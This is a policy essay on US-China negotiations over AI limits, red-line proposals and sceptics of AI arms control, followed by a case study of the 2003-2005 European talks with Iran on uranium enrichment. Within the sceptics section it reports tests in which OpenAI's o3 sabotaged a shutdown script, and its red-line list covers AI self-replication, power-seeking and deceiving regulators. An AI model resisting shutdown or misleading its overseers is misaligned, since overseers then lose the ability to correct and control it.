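Few of the people who want broad cooperation on AI argue from this theory. The writer Robert Wright argues from the relationship between the United States and China. In July 2026, in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he discussed a remark by Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk, that a treaty with China would have to be "on the table". Harris wants the American government to be able to hold back dangerous models while it assesses them, but he fears that China would race ahead in the meantime. He thinks the United States could prevent that either by getting an enforceable treaty or by disrupting China's ability to build AI through means short of open war.

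Some hawks who take AI risk seriously point out that a treaty wouldn't require friendship, since the United States signed arms-control agreements with a hostile Soviet Union. Wright doubts that such "surgical collaboration" will be enough. As AI advances, he expects security to require increasingly detailed policy coordination, along with deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Those ties would produce what he calls "organic transparency", informal knowledge of the other country that supplements what a treaty's inspectors can learn.

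The Cold War treaties are some evidence against this view, because the superpowers reached them with little contact of that kind. But satellites could count missile silos, whereas they can't show what experiments an AI company is running, so informal knowledge may be more useful in AI than it was in arms control. Contact can also create suspicion. The September dispute over distillation arose because Chinese laboratories had access to American models.

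Wright calls for a broad relationship between the two governments, which is different from a multi-issue package. His argument does not require them to settle tariffs before agreeing to a limit on AI. He expects their official dialogue, which he understood in July to be about cybersecurity, to widen naturally if they can keep it going. An advocate of a narrow first agreement could accept all of this and disagree only about how much that agreement would achieve.

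### Several red lines at once

Others want breadth because they see several dangers that are too serious to leave for later. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of leading scientists from China and Western countries. In March 2024 they produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
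- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The last item is the best reason to put more than one limit in an agreement. A test for self-improvement is of little use on a system that can hide its capabilities, so a rule against deception could make the main limit easier to enforce. If that were its only purpose, it would hardly count as a separate issue. The rule on cyberattacks is more clearly separate, because two governments could leave it out without weakening a limit on self-improvement.

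The scientists also proposed that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met the agreed standard, and that the benefits of AI be shared broadly. A government that allowed a dangerous project would therefore risk its exports. The statement doesn't say who would pay for the shared benefits or which markets would close, and governments would bargain hardest over those questions. The scientists could agree on five lines fairly easily because none of them had to give up a weapon or a market.

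The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began on 22 September 2025, asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the call on the OECD's AI website, gives three reasons for acting internationally: AI risks cross borders, competition rewards countries and companies for putting speed before safety, and the public needs binding limits to trust the technology. These are good reasons for an international rule, but a treaty with a single red line would partly address each one.

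Linkage theory offers a better argument for a list. Suppose one state would gain 3 from a rule against help with biological weapons and lose 1 from a rule on cyberattack, while another would lose 1 from the first rule and gain 3 from the second. Each would reject one of the rules on its own, but both would accept the pair because each would gain 2 overall. This requires states to treat the list as a whole and to fear different things, whereas supporters of red lines usually emphasise consensus.

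### Can a call without specific lines guide a negotiation?

The Global Call's organisers put their examples of red lines in a separate set of questions and answers, and critics complained that the main text did not specify any. In their view, a demand for prohibitions on unacceptable AI could describe almost any AI regulation, and most of the examples have no clear trigger. They thought that people had signed with very different rules in mind and would disagree once somebody wrote them down.

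Defenders replied that the exact wording has to be negotiated, and that naming specific lines would probably have ended the project. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and some versions seemed likely to do more harm than good. Defenders also denied that the call was empty, since it asks for hard international prohibitions, a means of enforcing them and a date. They said a treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to set and revise the thresholds. The important thing is to have a number, even a somewhat arbitrary one like those aviation and nuclear regulators choose for acceptable risk.

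The supporters accept in their own article that a red line needs a definition precise enough for testing. They suggest marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication looks fairly manageable because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much harder to define, because an AI system that looks for more computing power to finish a user's task could be doing its job or breaking the rule.

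The defenders are right that a vague call was a reasonable first step, because it can put a subject on the agenda and give diplomats a deadline. But it can't guide the bargaining. A government can't judge what it would give up under a rule on self-improvement until it knows whether the rule stops only fully automated research or also the coding assistants its companies use every day. Until then, it can't say what it would want in return or weigh the rule against concessions on other issues. Negotiators would need a draft to work from, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written.

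### A slowdown of the whole frontier

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants an agreement that would slow the whole frontier. Lifland (2026) explains its position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is far shorter, at eight months by McGuire's estimate, so the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down alone.

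Lifland also estimates the effect of a narrower measure, Amodei's proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the group's forecasting model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Others may not accept the group's model. Lifland still welcomes the waiting period as a first step and would make it longer.

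These estimates support a deeper agreement more than a broader one. A two-year waiting period would cover the same capability but delay it much longer. The group's preferred deal is broad in that it would slow frontier development generally, but it need not include tariffs or Taiwan.

The group proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. An actual pause would be more credible than an offer to pause. But it would also give China part of what it might have bargained for, and China could use the time to catch up before deciding whether to sign.

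## The US-China talks on AI and the case against binding limits

The United States and China have held official discussions on AI since 2024. These have produced one agreed sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a spoken understanding on military AI, none of which limits what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to start talks on AI risk and whether their governments could manage some of it together. Officials met in Geneva the following May to work out an agenda. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability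 as "a trap".

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thinks they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". The R Street Institute partly blames Beijing's decision to send diplomats rather than engineers. Sullivan, more charitably, says China was focused on using AI in its economy, so warnings about losing control of far more advanced systems seemed remote. Daniel Remler, another American participant, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or unaware of the danger.

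All these named witnesses are American, and a Chinese participant might reply that export controls belonged on any agenda about AI. Still, the meeting poses a problem for those who advise keeping chips out of safety talks, because the Chinese side raised chips even though the Americans had come to discuss safety.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Hardly anyone would argue for letting AI make that decision, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to a commentary in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. If so, officials began work on it well before they met in Geneva. The commentary explains that Beijing treats no statement on an important security matter as trivial, and that Chinese officials have long been sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar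 wording in multilateral bodies.

Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He says they did not seem particularly interested. The statement scheduled no further meetings and created no obligations, so the new administration could drop the dialogue without withdrawing from anything.

### The return to talks in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about it in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May and September summits together with agreements to communicate better on AI risks, set up bodies for trade and investment, reduce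 tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027. The two sides did not hold an AI dialogue until September, so on AI the May summit seems to have produced only a decision to talk.

China's commerce ministry counted the September meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng as both the first AI dialogue and part of the eighth round of economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. On AI, American officials proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of incidents affecting national security.

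Trump and Xi then met at the White House. War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence and foreign policy, quotes both governments' accounts of the result. According to the American account, the leaders agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and on a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese account referred to continuing the dialogue, exchanging views on risks and benefits, jointly preventing misuse, and keeping AI under human control. The summit also covered other issues, including Iran's nuclear programme, tolls on international waterways and North Korea, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

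The channel still lacked working rules two months later. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Both sides expected to take up such details in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a reprint from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites people involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short in September. It lists three directions for the next meeting. The governments could agree on a scale for grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails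 to report. They could also place AI within a wider exchange in which China would take a full part and more countries would have a voice. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command.

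It is unclear whether this exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the meeting within the trade framework. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled. No press confirmation that the delegations had met was apparent by 28 November. UDN also gives the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would miss the date in the American account but meet UDN's deadline.

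### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

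China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander's single approval of an entire operation would be enough, or whether each strike would need separate approval. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. They would then be involved in every decision without really making it.

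Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such rentals had been on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rules violated the leaders' understandings. But Beijing didn't retaliate at once, and it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony.

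The US and China reached an understanding on military AI despite their dispute over chips, which is some evidence that governments can keep the two issues separate. But the understanding required neither side to give anything up, so neither could have gained much by withholding its agreement.

### How far the record supports a narrow start

Every result so far concerns a single subject or a procedure for talks. No public account suggests that either government made an AI result depend on tariffs or chips, so the 2026 agreements were not package deals, even though they came out of summits with crowded agendas. Center draws a similar lesson from his own failed talks. He thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI is unlikely, but the two countries might agree in small areas where both face specific national security risks.

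The pace of the talks offers less support for a narrow scope. The sentence on nuclear launch took more than a year. The incident channel came about four months after the May summit. The Shenzhen understanding followed two months later, even though it covers far more than nuclear weapons. The faster results came while Bessent and He Lifeng were also negotiating trade.

Fear of Mythos and a run of summits seem to explain the difference better than scope does. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. By the end of September, the two countries had formal talks. The form of each agreement also matters, because officials in 2024 had to agree on text that both governments would publish, whereas the two presidents could reach the Shenzhen understanding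 in conversation.

Putting AI under the trade talks gives the subject regular meetings and senior chairs, which the Geneva process never had. But it also makes the AI dialogue depend on the trade truce. If the truce lapsed in January and the trade talks stopped, the dialogue would need a new forum. The R Street Institute also objects that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety, and that its negotiators might offer binding commitments just to have something to announce at a summit.

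Neither government appears to have proposed a real limit, so the record can't show how long one would take to negotiate. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A rule on automated AI research would require much more of both countries than anything they have agreed to so far.

### The case for signing nothing

Sceptics think a binding limit would be a mistake even if negotiators could agree on one, first because it would be hard to verify. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by tonnage, and the R Street Institute finds nothing in AI that inspectors could measure in the same way. The number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

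Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank. They observe that a single model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help with protein design in a single day, with no change that an inspector could see. A note at the end discloses that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors. The reasoning may still be sound, but it carries less weight as expert testimony.

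If nobody can check compliance with an agreement, the party that honours it loses out. R Street's historical cases show two ways this can happen. Japan openly left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Each treaty dealt with only one kind of weapon, but that narrow scope didn't prevent either failure.

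Dodge and Hochberg believe that China would have the advantage in such a contest. American law would make American companies comply, but the Communist Party could quietly exempt Chinese ones. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. Detecting a violation might not help either, since the other powers knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing.

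More recent dealings with China add to the suspicion. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party. Washington now believes that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration both hurt American companies.

The sceptics disagree about what to do instead. R Street would keep talking to Beijing, on the model of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral frameworks on AI "a diversion at best". They would deny China and its allies chips, cloud computing, software and talent as broadly as possible, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

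### The negotiators' forecast

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, do not oppose limits. In 2026 they interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Liron Shapira, who hosted the brothers on his podcast, summarizes their conclusion as saying that a treaty won't happen if the status quo continues.

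On the podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and said the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist today. He expects the politics to change only after an AI system causes deaths on a large scale. His example is a blackout that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. He expects Trump would then deal directly with Xi, and the brothers want the United States to have its means of enforcement ready by then.

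The Senate objection is about a deal's legal form. A president can make an executive agreement without a two-thirds vote, though a successor can easily abandon it, as the lapse of the AI talks after 2024 suggests. Verification is the more serious problem because any binding deal would need it, whatever its legal form. If a deal might have to be reached within days of a disaster, governments would need to develop verification tools beforehand.

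### Replies to the sceptics

The Biological Weapons Convention supports R Street's conclusion better than the naval treaty does. Hidden cheating did not cause the naval treaty to fail, since tonnage could be counted and Japan left openly. R Street also says the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, and people who want to slow AI so that safety research can catch up would welcome a delay that long. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet programme stayed hidden. That is a reason not to sign a ban that nobody can inspect, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could check a limit on AI.

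Whether a limit benefits the United States depends partly on how reliably inspectors can catch cheating. Suppose an unrestrained race is worth 0 to the United States, mutual restraint is worth +4, and keeping a limit while China secretly breaks it is worth −10. If China is as likely to cheat as not, a limit without inspections is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, and the sceptics are right to refuse it. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch any cheating early enough for the United States to resume development without loss. The limit is then worth 2 − 5(1 − *d*), which is positive if *d* is above 60%.

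The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the two sides disagree. If the harm to the United States from a secret lead in automated AI research were 100 instead of 10, inspectors would need to catch more than 96% of cheating in time, and the sceptics would have a strong case. If the harm stays at 10 but restraint is worth 40 instead of 4 because the race is so dangerous, even an unverified limit is worth signing.

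Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that the race is dangerous. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that current training can produce systems that resist being switched off, at least in contrived tests. Yet they recommend going as quickly as possible, and they don't explain why a country that builds such systems first would be able to control them.

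Their alternative has enforcement problems too. They argue that computing power can't be inspected or capped, but they would control chip exports and cloud access, and even track "the chips already in the wild". They admit that current controls leak, citing an alleged fraud in Singapore over AI servers and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls have the advantage over a treaty that they need no cooperation from Beijing and still do some good when they partly fail. But a government that could track chips closely enough to deny them to China would also have some of what it needs to verify a limit.

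Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. But the Americans who went to Geneva met Chinese officials who feared that a limit was an American trap. China may favour international rules of its own design and distrust American ones, but the two sides clearly have much the same suspicions of each other.

War on the Rocks accepts much of the sceptics' case against arms control. It agrees that cheating would be hard to detect and that the great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The article proposes judging the talks with China as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's capability. The two countries can both want to avoid an accidental war without trusting each other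 much. According to the article, they came close to one in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, because of an intelligence report that an AI system had produced and that turned out to be false.

The Cold War offers several examples. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987 and extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures can fail easily. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required by one such measure, the Vienna Document. The article suggests that even then, a break with expected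 behaviour can serve as an early warning.

R Street would agree with most of this, since it also uses the hotline as its model. It is less clear whether an incident channel can be useful if it is entirely voluntary. A government whose laboratory has lost control of a model will be tempted to stay silent, out of embarrassment or to protect its secrets. The Chinese proposal for reporting deadlines, with consequences for missing them, is meant to counter that temptation. It would be a binding commitment of the kind R Street wants negotiators to avoid under any circumstances, although it would not slow anyone's research.

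## The 2003 to 2005 talks on Iran's uranium enrichment

The US-China talks have not yet tested a real limit on what either country may build. Britain, France and Germany (the EU3) tried to negotiate such a limit with Iran between 2003 and 2005. Iran twice agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, each time after at most a few months of bargaining. The two sides then spent much of 2005 trying and failing to turn the suspension into a lasting agreement that also covered trade, technology and security. The case is useful because the same governments tried both a narrow agreement and a multi-issue one to address the same danger.

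### Why the Europeans singled out enrichment

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in a series of centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs roughly 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a country that has made 4% fuel has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material.

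The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium for civilian use under inspection, so Iran could claim a right to do so. Other governments were alarmed that Iran had hidden its work. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could produce plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Iran had declared neither to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. American intelligence already knew about both, according to *European efforts to solve the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme* (Meier, 2013). Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, saw Natanz in February 2003 and found it "stunning". His inspectors did not believe Iran's claim that it had developed its centrifuges alone.

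The European Union was already holding talks with Iran on trade, politics and terrorism. Its press statement on the first round, in December 2002, did not mention the nuclear programme. Fear of war later pushed the Europeans towards a narrower agenda. The United States had named both Iran and Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in 2002, and when it invaded Iraq in March 2003, many people expected Iran to be next.

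### The Tehran statement of October 2003

In August 2003 the three European foreign ministers wrote to Iran offering technical cooperation if it halted enrichment and accepted an additional protocol, which would give inspectors stronger powers to look for undeclared work. The United States tried to stop them sending the letter. In September the IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution, drafted by the three countries, that called on Iran to suspend all further enrichment-related activity. The board gave Iran until 31 October to meet its demands. The ministers flew to Tehran on 20 October and issued a joint statement with Iran the next day.

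Iran agreed to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel), sign the protocol and answer the inspectors' questions. In return, the ministers recognised its right to peaceful nuclear energy. They also offered the prospect of "easier access to modern technology and supplies" (quoted in Meier) once Iran had settled all outside doubts about its programme.

Iran's suspension was narrow and took effect soon afterwards. The benefits promised in return were broad but would come later, with no figures or dates specified. Meier explains that the Europeans held back their main incentive, a trade and cooperation agreement, until overall relations had improved. They also could not promise Iran membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), because that depended on American support.

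The statement came about ten weeks after the letter. The short agenda was only one reason for the speed, because Iran also faced a deadline, a possible referral to the UN Security Council and American troops in neighboring Iraq. Bush administration officials regarded the statement as a "concessionary side deal" that delayed the referral for years.

Iran and the Europeans soon disagreed about how much Iran had suspended. The Tehran statement left it to the IAEA to define the suspension. Iran stopped running centrifuges with uranium but went on making parts for them. In February 2004 it agreed to stop making and assembling the parts too, but it resumed that work in the summer, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran that the EU3 had drafted. Iran was still not enriching uranium, but in September it announced that it had begun a preparatory step, converting 37 tons of uranium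 concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use.

### The Paris Agreement of November 2004

The second agreement closed most of these gaps. It covered the manufacture and import of centrifuges and their parts; the assembly, installation, testing and operation of centrifuges; any work on separating plutonium; and all tests or production at a conversion plant. The longer list made the suspension harder to get around, but it did not make the agreement a package, because all the banned activities were still steps towards a single capability, the production of bomb material.

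The Europeans accepted that the suspension was voluntary and imposed no legal obligation. Both sides agreed that keeping it in place was essential while they negotiated long-term arrangements, which were to provide "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. In return, Iran would get "firm guarantees on nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and firm commitments on security issues", according to the text quoted in *EU3 negotiations with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Ingram, 2005).

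The Paris Agreement was an interim agreement, with a package planned to follow it. Iran could restart work if the talks disappointed it, and the EU3 could then send the case to the Security Council. Three working groups started in December, on nuclear matters, on technology and economic cooperation, and on politics and security. Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, had joined the negotiations in November, and the EU then formally approved the three countries' role. Meier points out that they needed this approval to offer incentives on behalf of every member state. To offer more, the EU3 therefore had to involve governments that had no seat in the talks. By September 2005, about half a dozen of these governments were openly questioning the EU3's authority to negotiate for the EU.

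### The spring of 2005

The working groups found it easier to make progress on side issues than on enrichment. In a letter of 10 March, the three ministers reported some common ground with Iran on terrorism and drug trafficking, and an offer to help Iran prepare for WTO negotiations. They admitted that the talks as a whole were not moving "as fast as we would wish". The main obstacle was disagreement over the meaning of "objective guarantees", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Offer Fails to End EU-Iran Impasse*. The Europeans took it to mean that Iran would give up centrifuge enrichment completely. Iranian officials repeatedly said that they would never do so and that IAEA monitoring was a sufficient guarantee.

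On 11 March the United States offered Iran incentives without joining the talks. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, dropped the American objection to Iran's WTO application and said Washington would consider, case by case, licensing spare parts for Iranian civilian aircraft. The Europeans had asked for both. In exchange, according to Ingram, they agreed to oppose any resumption of enrichment outright and to support a referral to the Security Council if Iran resumed it. That commitment left them less room to bargain over enrichment. Hossein Mousavian, a senior Iranian official, dismissed the American incentives as insignificant.

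In Paris on 23 March, Iran proposed its own package, a phased plan under which it would keep its enrichment program. Iran would limit enrichment to the low level used in reactors, turn the enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, and let inspectors stay permanently at its plants. The Europeans would open their markets and help build power reactors. In the last phase, Iran would begin full-scale enrichment at Natanz.

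An American official and a European diplomat told the Arms Control Association that Iran had informally suggested a plant of about 3,000 centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. Iran had a pilot plant of 164 centrifuges and wanted a commercial plant of more than 50,000. Under the suggestion, Iran would also ratify the additional protocol and allow "intrusive" inspections elsewhere, though it apparently gave no details.

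A rough calculation helps explain why the number satisfied nobody. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. If each centrifuge did about 2 units a year, 3,000 would do 6,000. Fueling a large power reactor takes around 100,000 units a year, so the plant would have supplied only about a twentieth of one reactor's fuel. But about 5,000 units are enough to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. If Iran had expelled the inspectors, the plant could have produced about that much each year.

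The American official worried instead that people trained at a declared plant could use their expertise in a secret one. That worry would apply almost as much to 500 centrifuges as to 3,000, so a lower number would not have resolved it. American officials believed that Iran had not yet mastered key steps, such as making the gas and running centrifuges for long periods, although Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, acknowledged that intelligence on the programme was limited.

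In May Iran reportedly asked the EU3 to accept conversion alone. Russia would enrich the converted uranium and return it as finished fuel, and Iran would later ship the used fuel back to Russia. This was closer to the European position than the proposal for 3,000 centrifuges, because the agreement would have given Iran no experience of running an enrichment plant. But Iran could still have made feed gas for a hidden plant. After a meeting in Geneva on 25 May, the Europeans promised detailed proposals by early August, provided the suspension continued.

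### The August offer and its rejection

Iran told the IAEA on 1 August, before it had received the proposals, that it would resume conversion at its plant in Isfahan. The Europeans presented their offer on 5 August.

| Subject | What Iran would do | What Iran would get |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Make a binding commitment to do no fuel-cycle work except building and running light-water reactors | Access to foreign fuel at market prices, and a reserve in a third country |
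| Reactors | Stop building the heavy-water reactor at Arak and return used fuel to the supplier | Recognition of its right to civil nuclear power, and help with research |
| Inspection | Ratify the additional protocol by the end of 2005 and promise not to leave the nonproliferation treaty | Normal standing as a customer for civil nuclear technology |
| Security | Cooperate against terrorism and the spread of weapons | Existing British and French assurances on nuclear weapons, restated for Iran |
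| Trade | No major demand | Support at the WTO, renewed trade talks, and cooperation on energy and transport |

The offer covered several issues, but its central demand was still that Iran give up one capability. Most of the added issues were incentives for Iran to agree. Iran rejected the offer within days, objecting that it denied Iran's treaty rights and gave too little in return. On 8 August technicians at Isfahan openly resumed feeding uranium concentrate into the conversion process, though enrichment itself remained suspended.

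On 24 September the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. The finding concerned Iran's earlier concealment, most of which inspectors had documented by November 2003. The board could not base it on a breach of the Paris Agreement, because the suspension was voluntary. The Europeans had earlier toned down board resolutions to give diplomacy a chance, so the threat of a formal finding had helped keep the suspension in place.

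In January 2006 Iran removed the IAEA seals at Natanz and announced that it would resume enrichment research. The EU3 declared that the talks had reached a dead end, and on 4 February the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

The suspensions stopped enrichment, the most sensitive step, for a little over two years. Meanwhile, Iran prepared for it by finishing much of the conversion plant at Isfahan. Hassan Rouhani, who led the Iranian negotiators until August 2005, later told an Iranian audience that the calm created by the talks had allowed Iran to complete the work there.

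### Explanations of the failure

The record best supports the view that no middle position on enrichment was acceptable to both sides. From the start of the working groups until the August offer, the Europeans wanted Iran to do no enrichment and Iran insisted on doing some. When the leading industrial countries called in June for Iran to keep all fuel-cycle work suspended, Iran's foreign ministry said this was utterly out of the question. The United States also played a part in the deadlock. Ingram thought in July that the Europeans would have to consider allowing limited enrichment to get a settlement, but that American opposition stood in the way. Meier finds that European influence shrank as European and American policy grew closer.

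A compromise on the number of centrifuges was possible in principle, since the 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran run about 5,000. But that does not show that Washington could have accepted a similar number in 2005, when a complete end to enrichment still seemed achievable. By 2015, Iran had many thousands of centrifuges, and sanctions had made refusing a deal more damaging for Iran.

Others blame the imbalance between precise demands and vague incentives. Iran was to ratify a protocol by a set date and stop work at named sites, while the Europeans spoke of cooperation and support. The American offer in March was equally cautious. Washington would not block an application to begin WTO talks, which could last for years, and it would consider aircraft parts case by case. Ingram urged the EU3 to specify what they could provide, and Meier criticises them for seeking tactical advantage instead of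 comprehensively addressing Iran's concerns. But Iranian officials had said before August that economic incentives would not persuade them to end enrichment. Iran also announced the return to conversion four days before it received the Europeans' August offer, so the wording of the offer can't have caused the decision, though Iranian leaders may have guessed from months of talks that it would be poor.

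Security was probably the most valuable thing missing from the talks. American forces were in Afghanistan and Iraq, which both border Iran, and White House officials refused to rule out military action. Britain and France could promise not to use their own nuclear weapons, but Iran was not worried about a British or French attack. Ingram concluded that Iran needed legally binding security assurances. Only the United States could have given one that mattered, and it refused to join the talks. Nobody knows whether Iran would have given up enrichment for such an assurance, because it was never offered. A government that feared attack might also have wanted to keep the option of building a bomb even if the United States had signed one.

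The two sides also disagreed about what "suspension" meant. The Paris Agreement largely settled the technical part of the dispute by listing the activities covered, but a deeper disagreement remained over how the suspension would end. Iran saw it as a temporary gesture while the parties worked out how Iran could enrich under supervision, whereas the Americans and Europeans saw it as the beginning of a permanent stop. In May 2005 Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, told the Senate that Iran should maintain the suspension and negotiate the "eventual cessation and dismantling" of its sensitive fuel-cycle work. The Paris text left the disagreement unresolved because phrases such as "objective guarantees" could mean either strict monitoring or no enrichment at all. That ambiguity made the agreement easier to sign in November 2004 but left the hardest question for 2005.

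Iran's presidential election is the easiest explanation to overstate. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the run-off on 24 June and took office on 3 August. Two days before he took office, Mohammad Khatami's outgoing government had told the IAEA that Iran would resume conversion. Khatami's government had also refused to give up enrichment in March, when few people expected Ahmadinejad to become president. After his victory, Ahmadinejad said that Iran would continue both the talks and its nuclear technology, which was close to the existing policy. The election may still have hardened Iran's conduct later in the year. Ahmadinejad replaced Rouhani, and Iran restarted work at Natanz five months into the new presidency.

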